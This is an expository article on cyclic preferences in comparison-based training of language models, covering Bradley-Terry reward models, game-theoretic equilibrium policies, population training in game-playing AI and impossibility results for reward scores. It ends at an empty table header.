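# Cyclic preferences over AI responses and the limits of training a single policy

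## Preference cycles and how models are trained from comparisons

A preference cycle is a set of three or more options in which people prefer each option to the next and the last to the first. Cycles matter in AI because developers train language models partly on comparisons. A person, or another AI model acting as judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. The usual methods assume that the responses to a prompt can be ranked from worst to best, which is impossible when preferences form a cycle.

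Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a sprained ankle, and there are three possible answers. A is two lines long, B is a page of explanation, and C mostly advises a visit to the doctor. Ana ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent. But if the three people vote on the answers in pairs, A beats B (Ben dissents), B beats C (Chloe dissents) and C beats A (Ana dissents), each time by two votes to one. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A circle of majority votes like this one is called a Condorcet cycle.

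Developers of game-playing AI have encountered cycles among strategies, and they usually respond by training many agents against one another rather than a single agent. Whether language models need something similar depends first on how their training uses comparisons.

### From comparisons to a policy

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text, and then learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons usually come after that. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as two steps: developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

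The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to choices. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The log-odds of a preference (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice) equal the difference between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula follows if each response has a fixed worth plus some random variation on each occasion, the variation has a Gumbel distribution, and the judge picks whichever response comes out higher. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then under this model A must beat C 88% of the time. To fit the network, developers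 minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the data, a loss that is large when the losing response has a much higher score than the winner.

In the reinforcement learning step the language model counts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model before this step, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the reference probabilities. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, scoring one point above another response multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a small error in the scores can change the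 probabilities a lot. Without any penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring response every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this outcome under the name "preference collapse".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the exact solution to express the difference between two responses' scores in terms of the policy. This difference equals β times the difference between the two responses' log-probability changes, where each change is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. DPO then fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

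All of this pools the judges' votes. When people disagree, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This result assumes unlimited data and a score that can take any value for each response. The three ankle answers all have a Borda score of one half, so they get equal rewards, and reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy's proportions unchanged.

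The tie holds only if the judges see the three answers equally often. If half of the candidates are long answers of type B, and A and C make up a quarter each, A rises to the top with a Borda score of 54% and C falls to 46%. The judges' preferences haven't changed, but they now compare A more often with B, which it beats. So in a cycle the learned order can come entirely from the sampling. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, in which case responses rank by the number of pairwise contests they win. The three ankle answers then tie with one win each.

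### How much of current training uses comparisons

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, developers often train without comparisons. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable rewards only, on the grounds that every training prompt has an unambiguous test of correctness and a reward model would add noise. Conversation has no such test, so developers still use comparisons there. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage that trains the model to score higher on a conventional reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which covers a model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes RLHF alongside several stages of training on tool use and software tasks.

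NVIDIA's documents also show a change in how responses are compared. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a language model that reads the conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this type compares every pair among the responses that the policy produces for a prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) drops comparisons among the policy's own responses when training its "alignment teacher", a model with strong chat abilities, and instead compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model. (The "cyclical format" of the earlier scheme refers to the schedule of comparisons, not to cyclic preferences.) The document does not discuss it, but comparing every response with the same fixed response gives each a single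 number, so a cycle among the responses cannot show up in the training signal.

The largest laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written account of how the model should behave, and also mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection". OpenAI trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning and gets some of its data from human trainers. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web text, partners' data, user conversations and synthetic data, and gives no figure for comparisons. Comparisons are clearly still in use, but nobody outside these companies can say how much of the final behaviour comes from them.

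### Three failures that look alike

Writers on this subject tend to use "intransitive" for three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One person's choices can form a cycle. A judge might prefer response A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more specific, and C to A because it is safer. Cycles arise most naturally when options have several features and a different feature decides each pair, which is the starting point of *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024). *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) cites experiments that report such cycles, starting with the psychologist Amos Tversky's in 1969, and papers that dispute how common they are.

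Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do. Better judging would not remove the cycle in Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes, because it comes from real differences in what they want.

Bradley-Terry can also rank responses wrongly when there is no cycle, if the win rates don't fit the model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B with 60% of the votes, A beats C with 60%, and B beats C with 88%. These majorities imply the ranking A, B, C. But if judges see the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, and more data would not correct this, because B's large win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

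Xing attributes such numbers to the judges' limited attention. In the example, A is much better than C, but the difference takes effort to notice, while the smaller difference between B and C is obvious. A vote near 50–50 can therefore mean either that two responses are equally good or that the judges missed the difference, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

Statisticians have grades of transitivity that keep these cases separate. For any three options where A beats B and B beats C at least half the time:

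- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the more lopsided of the other two results.
- Linear stochastic transitivity requires that every option have a score, and that each probability be a fixed increasing function of the score difference. Bradley-Terry is the case where that function is σ.

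Xing's example passes the weak grade but not the strong one, which would require A to get 88% against C. A Condorcet cycle fails all three grades. Only a failure of the weak grade is a cycle, and real votes will probably never satisfy the linear grade exactly, so a statistical test that rejects Bradley-Terry is little evidence of cycles.

### Splitting the log-odds

We can measure exactly how far a set of preferences departs from any scoring. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced the method to the study of rankings, and Xing applies it to log-odds. Scores can reproduce a set of log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Changes in height on a walk behave the same way, because the climbs and descents cancel when the walker returns to the start.

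With three options, the cyclic part is one third of the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. It is the same for all three pairs. Subtracting it from each pair's log-odds leaves three values that sum to zero, so they can be written as differences between the options' scores. The table shows this calculation for the ankle votes, where each two-to-one result has log-odds of 0.69, and for an example from Singh and Davidov that adds a cycle to an evenly spaced ranking.

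| Case | Contest | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle votes | A over B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| | B over C | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| | C over A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ranking plus cycle | A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The ankle votes form a pure cycle, so scores explain nothing in them. In the other case, the ranking is clearly A, B, C. A beats B with 88%, B beats C with 88%, and A beats C with 73%. These preferences still have a cyclic part, which shows in A doing worse against C than against B, even though C ranks lower.

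The cyclic share is the sum of the squared cyclic parts divided by the sum of the squared log-odds. It is 100% for the ankle votes and one third (3 out of 9) for the ranking with a cycle added to it. Singh and Davidov calculate that, if α is the strength of the ranking and β the strength of the cycle, strong transitivity needs α above 2β, but the majority ranking survives until α falls to half of β. The majority ranking can therefore hold despite a large cyclic part. For any triangle whose pairs count equally, simple algebra shows that a majority cycle is impossible unless the cyclic share exceeds one third, and certain once it exceeds two thirds. Xing's three percentages have a cyclic share of 31%, which is too low for a majority cycle but enough to put the wrong response on top.

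The cyclic share needs to be read alongside the margin, which is how far each preference probability lies from one half. Three contests that all go 51 to 49 in a circle have a cyclic share of 100%, as the ankle votes do, but hardly anyone would mind which answer won. By Xing's result, the information lost by forcing scores onto the data is roughly one eighth of the average squared cyclic part, or about 0.08 bits per comparison for the ankle votes and 0.0003 bits for the 51–49 circle.

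A preference model can also represent the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences together. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compute the log-odds that one response beats another as a score difference plus a second term that depends on a vector for each response. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and a response beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it, so three responses spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. Deciding what a policy should do about a cycle is a separate problem, and the standard treatment comes from game theory.

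### Rock-paper-scissors and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example, in which every fixed choice loses to some other choice. A player can do better by choosing at random, but the probabilities matter. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. If the player instead chooses each a third of the time, every opponent breaks even on average. When both players do this, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

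Huang and colleagues treat preferences over responses as a game of this type. Two policies each submit a response to the same prompt, and the judge picks one. The preference for π over π′ is the probability that π's response wins, averaged over the responses the two policies might draw. The goal of training is a policy whose lowest win probability against any opponent is as high as possible. Since both sides play by the same rules, that lowest probability is exactly one half. An equilibrium policy is therefore one that no other policy beats more than half the time, and at least one exists for any finite set of responses.

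For the ankle question, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. But if A beats B with 90% of the votes, while B beats C and C beats A with 60% each, the policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. A has the largest win, but C gets the largest share because it is the only answer that beats A.

When one option beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always gives that option. In Xing's example, it always gives A, whereas reward-model training with a light penalty would tend toward B. The equilibrium approach can therefore differ from RLHF even without a preference cycle. A mixed equilibrium policy is still a single policy, because it mixes by assigning probabilities to different responses, and language models ordinarily draw their responses at random anyway.

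### What cycles might defeat

Whether cycles defeat the training of one model is really three questions, with quite different answers in prospect.

By definition, no single score can represent a Condorcet cycle, and there are proofs that such cycles are likely under certain assumptions. The definition does not determine whether cycles make up a large enough share of actual judgments of AI responses, and have large enough margins, to matter.

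When preferences are cyclic, an equilibrium policy exists, but a training run might never settle on it. If the current model favours A, training it towards whichever response beats its current favourite would move it to C, then B, then back to A. Developers normally release the last iterate, the model at the end of training, so the model released from such a run would depend on when they stopped. Possible remedies include keeping a population of other policies as opponents during training and changing the update rule.

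Even a perfect equilibrium policy gives Ana her favourite ankle answer a third of the time and her least favourite just as often, and it does no better for Ben or Chloe. If each person could choose among three models instead, everyone would get their favourite every time. This argument against deploying a single model requires only that people want different things. It would be just as strong without a cycle, for example if two of the three agreed completely and the majority had a clear winner.

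## The case from game-playing AI for training populations

Developers of game-playing AI began to train agents against populations of opponents because a simpler method, self-play, sometimes led agents to cycle through the same strategies without improving. In self-play, an agent trains against its current self, and after a few rounds of learning to beat its last strategy, it may return to the one it started with.

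In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, make the most general argument for training a population of agents. They argue that the games people like to play contain enormous cycles, and that an agent needs many different opponents to get past them. If judgments of AI responses had the same structure, developers of language models would have good reason to train populations too.

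### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that the strategies in most games people play form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because only a few strategies lose to everything else. It is widest at middling skill, where an opening that works well against one style fails against another. It narrows again towards the top because the outcome between very strong players depends more on skill than on style.

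They derive this shape from what makes a game worth playing. A game has to reward practice, so that an experienced player usually beats a novice, and it has to offer several styles worth trying. Rock-paper-scissors offers variety but doesn't reward practice, which they think is why people hardly ever use it to measure skill.

### A proof that long cycles exist

The middle of the top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this with a construction that has little to do with good play:

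1. Write down any table of wins, draws and losses among a set of numbered strategies. It can be one long cycle.
2. Have each strategy use its first moves as a code for its own number, and read the opponent's number from the opponent's first moves.
3. Have both strategies look up that pair of numbers in the table, which is part of their instructions.
4. Have them play out the result in the table, with the designated loser throwing the game.

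The construction works as long as both a win and a loss are still possible after the players exchange numbers. A game is "n-bit communicative" if each player can send n bits of information while both outcomes are still possible. n bits can encode 2^n different numbers, so every possible pattern of results among 2^n strategies occurs somewhere in the game.

For Tic-Tac-Toe, a calculation over the whole game tree gives 5.58 bits. Since 2^5.58 is just under 48, any 47-by-47 pattern of results exists among Tic-Tac-Toe strategies. Go is too large for that calculation, but it has a simple lower bound. If each player fills 180 points on their own half of the board, the order in which they do so can encode at least 1,000 bits, and the player meant to lose can then resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. For ten minutes of a video game such as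 StarCraft, the same reasoning gives at least 36,000 bits.

The strategies in these cycles are very weak. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely ever to use them, and that the theorem does not establish the spinning-top shape. Their second calculation comes closer to establishing it. They restricted Tic-Tac-Toe to programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, and the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the programs looked further. This fits a top that narrows as skill increases, though only in one very small game.

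### Why a large enough population makes progress

Suppose a game has six strategies: a weak and a strong version each of rock, paper and scissors. The usual cycle holds within each trio, and every strong strategy beats every weak one. An agent that plays weak rock and looks for something better may find weak paper, then weak scissors, then weak rock again. Each strategy beats the one before it, but the agent never improves. If the developer keeps all three weak strategies as opponents and looks for a strategy that beats all of them, only the strong ones qualify.

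Real games don't divide so neatly into levels, so Czarnecki and colleagues introduce a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They compute an equilibrium over all the strategies in the game and put every strategy that has positive probability in it into the first cluster. Then they remove those strategies, repeat the process on the rest to get the second cluster, and so on until none remain. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads probability most evenly. In the example, the strong trio is the first cluster and the weak trio is the second. The size of a cluster measures how cyclic the game is at that level of strength.

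The main guarantee is that if the population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must come from a stronger cluster. This is because a cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even, on average, against every strategy in the same cluster or a weaker one, so at least one member of the cluster draws with or beats each of those strategies. In a game without cycles, every cluster has a single member, so one opponent is enough and plain self-play works.

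A developer cannot use this theorem to choose a population size. Measuring the clusters' sizes would require searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. Czarnecki and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of why population methods work in practice.

### The experiment on nine games

They tested the picture on nine games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on two small board sizes each, and StarCraft II. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10^567 distinct strategies, so they had to use a sample. For the board games, they took standard search programs, varied how far ahead the programs looked and their random choices, and added some programs that tried to lose. After removing duplicates, they had about 1,000 agents per board game. For StarCraft, they used 900 agents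 from AlphaStar, an earlier DeepMind project. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength.

They then simulated training with a population that starts as the k weakest agents. At each step, the weakest agent that beats the current population on average replaces the oldest member. With a small k, the population cycled in every game. Larger populations reached stronger agents before they got stuck. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments.

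Some artificial games behaved differently. In the "Elo game", each agent has one score and the Bradley-Terry formula determines results from those scores, so there are no cycles, and a population of one was enough. In the "Disc game", agents are random points in a disc and their relative angles largely decide who wins, much as in the circular arrangement of responses described earlier. No population size stopped the cycling. In Blotto, where two players each divide ten units among five fields and try to hold more fields than the other, the clusters kept growing as play got stronger. Any good division of the units can be rearranged across the fields into others that are just as good, and the best players have to mix among all of them.

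The argument for training against a population of opponents therefore applies only to games that have cycles but also let players improve beyond them. A population was unnecessary in a game without cycles, and it didn't help when the game was purely cyclic.

The simulation is also harsher than real training. Its agents don't learn, since each new member comes from a fixed list, and always admitting the weakest agent that qualifies makes progress as slow as possible. Czarnecki and colleagues chose this rule to imitate the small steps of ordinary training methods, but a learner that took larger steps might need fewer opponents. They also acknowledge that the shape found in StarCraft partly reflects how DeepMind trained the AlphaStar agents, since each had learned to beat earlier ones.

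### Evidence from human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for a spinning top in over a billion chess games between people. They sorted players into bands by Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, and treated each band as one strategy. Clusters were largest, and three-way cycles most common, between ratings of 1300 and 1700, which is also where most players are. When they repeated the simulated training on these data, it converged from a starting population of about 50.

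The population size required did not always match the size of the largest cluster. One reason, according to Sanjaya and colleagues, is that the theorem covers only a single step. A population that contains a whole cluster will gain a stronger member, but the new population may not contain a whole cluster.

It is unclear how much of this pattern comes from chess itself and how much from the way it was measured. Each rating band averages over players with many different styles, so a cycle among bands doesn't show that there is a cycle among styles. Neighbouring bands are almost evenly matched, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead in the data. Where two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that the Elo formula predicts, and those predictions can't form a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, so the method itself may have made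 the spinning top narrower at both ends.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, found much less cycling among elite players. They used 4.7 million online games between strong chess players and compared individuals instead of rating bands. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. Tournament results from StarCraft II were less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the spinning top, because elite players should be near its narrow tip. It also fits the simpler explanation that apparent cycles in chess are mostly noise that disappears with enough games.

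The "not additive" in the title refers to a separate problem. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale, so it also assumes that log-odds are additive. Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can misrank players even in a game without cycles, using an example of the same form as Xing's three responses.

Their remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The log-odds that player i beats player j are then

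v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j).

If all the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.2, 2 and 1 reproduce the 60%, 60% and 88% in Xing's example. The method can also represent cycles by adding similar components.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes another weakness of Elo, which is that its predictions can quickly get worse when near-copies of one agent join the pool. A reward model's ranking similarly depends on which responses the judges compare. The paper also cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in the chess data of Sanjaya and colleagues.

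These failures are a reason to replace the rating formula, but not to train a population, because in a transitive game an agent training by self-play against one opponent keeps improving even if Elo fits the results badly.

### How developers train populations

A standard method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Code-Space Response Oracles* as a loop. Each iteration plays all the current policies against one another and computes an equilibrium mixture of them. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture and adds that policy to the set.

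In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play only paper, so scissors is added next. Self-play would then go back to rock, but PSRO still has all three policies, and their equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no policy beats. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that PSRO converges to an equilibrium of the full game if every mixture and every best response is computed exactly. With neural networks, the best responses are approximate.

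AlphaStar is the best-known example of a related method. It reached the top "Grandmaster" level in StarCraft II in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call their population of opponents a league. It had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games in self-play, 50% against past members of the league, with a preference for those that beat them, and most of the rest against opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
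- Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. After they succeeded or ran out of time, main exploiters went back to their starting point and looked for another weakness, and league exploiters sometimes did the same. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies of earlier agents.

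Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, to see what each part contributed. The table combines two of these experiments. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

| Training set-up | Rating of the main agent |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
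| + penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| + rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 |

The exploiters clearly helped, which is good evidence that a varied population can find weaknesses ordinary training misses. But human data helped far more.

Self-play also did better than its reputation suggests, reaching a rating of 1,519, against 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and past opponents. But it was more prone to forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself. Its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept playing old opponents.

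A population can also fail to become diverse, and having many opponents is not enough if they are all alike. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt AlphaStar's league at the Chinese company Tencent with a small fraction of the computing power. In several attempts, their main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days, and the whole league used few types of unit. Performance improved after they added exploiters that started from different human strategies and made other changes to the training.

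Some evidence also suggests that populations are unnecessary even in games where self-play has a poor reputation. Murphy describes experiments on versions of Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Researchers measured how much a perfect opponent could win from each trained policy. Well-tuned methods that train a single policy did best, ahead of PSRO and several other methods designed for such games. The tuning mattered a lot. These methods needed a bonus for randomness between 0.05 and 2, whereas developers normally use at most 0.01. The games are tiny, and it isn't clear that the result would hold in a game like StarCraft.

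### From games to AI responses

The proof of enormous cycles does not apply when a judge compares two AI responses. It requires strategies that can observe each other and react, but each model writes its response without seeing the other's, so it cannot identify its rival or lose to it on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that every one-step game has zero bits, which is enough to number only one strategy, so the theorem does not guarantee any cycle. The proof also does not apply when a judge compares two whole conversations, because each model talks only to the user.

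One-step games can still be cyclic, as rock-paper-scissors shows. But the cycle is then in the rule that decides who wins, and for AI responses that rule is the judge's preference. If a judge ranks all responses consistently, there are no cycles, however many different responses the models can write. If a group's majority preferences are cyclic, those are the cycles that training will meet. Evidence about Go or StarCraft therefore can't tell us how common cycles are among responses; only evidence about judges can. (Contests in which models do react to each other, such as attack-and-defence training, are closer to the original theorem.)

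Cycles among responses also probably would not shrink as the responses got better. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, and strong players tend to agree about which moves are sound. People mostly agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one, so their differences may matter most when all the answers are good, as with the three answers about the sprained ankle. If those answers are typical, judging responses is more like Blotto than chess. Adding opponents would not get a model past such a cycle, because there would be no better answer beyond it.

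Czarnecki and colleagues also argue that a strong starting point, such as imitation of human play or the use of search, puts an agent higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles. This counts against using populations for language models. It could also explain why self-play combined with search produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, even though Go contains a cycle of 2^1000 strategies.

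Language models start with extensive imitation training, and the KL penalty in RLHF keeps them close to that starting point, much as a similar penalty did for AlphaStar. If the spinning-top account is right, they should need fewer training opponents than an agent that starts from nothing, and perhaps only one. However, AlphaStar and TStarBot-X also started from imitation, and both still gained from exploiters. The prediction also depends on cycles shrinking as quality rises. If cycles come from differences in taste between good answers, pretraining takes a model directly to the level of quality where they are most common.

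An experiment by Hennes and colleagues is weak evidence of what pretraining can replace. They had a language model write each new PSRO policy as a computer program, then tested the results in 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 hand-written programs. The score was the average result minus the worst loss to any one opponent. The best version of their method scored 122, and PSRO with ordinary neural networks scored −532. A single pretrained language model, with no training on the task, scored 126 by predicting the opponent's next move and countering it. However, its worst loss was larger than that of their best version (67 against 38), and the test rewards spotting patterns in weak opponents, which language models ought to be good at.

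Even if a population helped during training, a developer would not need to release it. DeepMind built a league of almost 900 players and entered one agent per race in its final evaluation. For single responses, releasing one policy loses nothing, because that policy can give every response the same overall probability as PSRO's whole mixture does.

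## The case that no reward score can represent group preferences

A reward model cannot reproduce a Condorcet cycle, but this matters only if judges' preferences contain cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles almost always occur. They prove that a score can match majority preferences whenever there are no cycles, and that a cycle is nearly certain once there are enough responses, under a common model of how people rank things.

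### When a suitable score exists

Liu and colleagues require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the scores need not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If no score can meet this standard, no Bradley-Terry score can predict the majorities correctly either. Assuming that no two responses tie, a suitable score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

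Half of the proof shows that no reward score can represent cyclic preferences. Each response in the cycle would need a higher score than the next, so the first would need a higher score than itself.

For the other half, we assume there is no cycle. From any response, we move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. We can never return to an earlier response, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, we must eventually reach one that nothing beats, and without ties it beats all the others. We give this response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the procedure with the rest. Every response then scores higher than all the responses it beats.

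You can detect any cycle by checking trios of responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

The proof also shows that a Condorcet winner always exists when there is no cycle, but one can exist when there is a cycle too. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses beat one another in a circle with 51%, 51% and 54% of the votes, and a fourth response beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51%. No score can match all six results, but if a model always gave the fourth response, no majority would prefer any of the others.

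Ordinary training may fail to find a suitable score where one exists, as in Xing's example. This can happen even if the judges notice every difference between the responses. Suppose two judges rank three responses A, B, C and three judges rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, and everyone prefers A to B, so there is no cycle. But A has the best average rank, and Bradley-Terry fitting puts it first.

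### How likely a cycle is

To calculate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues assume that people's rankings follow the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A judge draws a response at random for first place, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. Each judge draws a ranking independently, and no individual ranking contains a cycle. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call "impartial culture".

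Let m be the number of judges, at least three, and n the number of responses. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, then as n grows:

- The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches one exponentially fast.
- The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three judges and n^(−2/3) for five, and it approaches n^(−1) for large odd numbers of judges.

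The proof of the first result is easiest to follow with three judges and equal weights. Any three responses have six possible rankings, so three judges can rank them in 216 ways. Twelve of these produce a cycle, a probability of 1 in 18. If we divide all n responses into separate groups of three, cycles occur independently in each group, so the probability that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 responses, 94% with 150, and 99.7% with 300. The true probabilities are higher because, with 30 responses for example, this argument uses only ten of the 4,060 possible groups of three.

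The theorem is about finding at least one cycle among a huge number of trios of responses, so it is compatible with a low chance of a cycle in any single trio. Liu and colleagues simulated the case of three responses by choosing the share of people with each of the six rankings at random, and about 6% of these mixes produced a cycle. With three judges, equal weights and 30 responses, about 226 of the 4,060 trios would be cyclic on average.

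A rough calculation shows where n^(−1/2) comes from. With three judges, a response is a Condorcet winner only if no two judges rank the same rival above it. Among 10,000 responses, one in 100th place on two judges' lists has, on average, about one rival above it on both, so a winner has to be roughly in the top 100 on all three lists. Each response has about a one-in-a-million chance of that, so the chance that any of the 10,000 is a winner is about 1%, which is 1/√n. With four times as many responses, the chance would be half as large.

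Earlier work established this rate for equal weights. Liu and colleagues extend it to unequal weights and show that the probability still tends to zero if a small enough minority of judges have arbitrary rankings. They see the lack of a Condorcet winner as partly good, because an equilibrium policy must then mix several responses.

### Cycles that more judges would remove

Both theorems keep the number of judges fixed while the number of responses grows. This matters a great deal, because under the Luce model with unequal weights there are no cycles in the population the judges come from. A random person ranks A above B with probability

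w_A / (w_A + w_B),

where w_A and w_B are the weights. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If the whole population voted, the majorities would simply follow the weights.

The cycles in the theorem come from small samples. When there are enough responses, many have almost the same weight, and three judges will sometimes produce a cycle among three of these by chance. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles would disappear if the developer asked enough people. Liu and colleagues correctly point out that in practice the number of judges is limited while the number of possible responses is not. But if their model is right, a reward model that smooths out the panel's cycles gets closer to what the population wants.

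With exactly equal weights, adding judges raises the chance that a given trio of responses is cyclic, from 5.6% with three judges to about 8.8% with very many. But equal weights also make the population indifferent between every pair of responses, so the margins shrink as the panel grows. With 10,000 judges, a typical vote would be within about half a percentage point of 50–50.

The fixed limits on the weights also matter because they cap how many times more attractive one response can be than another, however many responses there are. Most of the texts a language model could produce when asked about a sprained ankle are useless, and nearly everyone would rank them below the sensible ones. A cycle among 300 responses could lie entirely among answers that no trained model would give. Such a cycle counts as a failure when judging a whole scoring system, but it makes little difference to someone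 who wants a good answer.

### Cycles from several criteria

A single judge can also have cyclic preferences if they prefer whichever response is better on most of several criteria, because they are in effect taking a majority vote across the criteria.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles of this kind in comparisons of whole models. They used results from HELM, a set of tests that records the speed and length of models' answers as well as their accuracy. One of these tests is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On its formal logic questions, three older models had the following results:

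| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
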